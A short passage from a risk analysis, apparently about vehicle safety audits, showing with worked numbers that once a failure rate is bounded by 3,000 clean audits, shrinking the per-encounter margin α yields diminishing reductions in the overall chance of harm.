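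This worry is justified whenever r has no measured bound. Once r has one, reducing α helps less and less. With α = 0.001 per encounter and 3,000 clean audits, the chance of harm is at most 0.2% per encounter, if the other steps in the table hold. Reducing α to 0.0001 lowers this to 0.11%, but reducing it again to 0.00001 only gets to 0.101%. At that point, the team would gain more from measuring another 3,000 cars than from wider margins.
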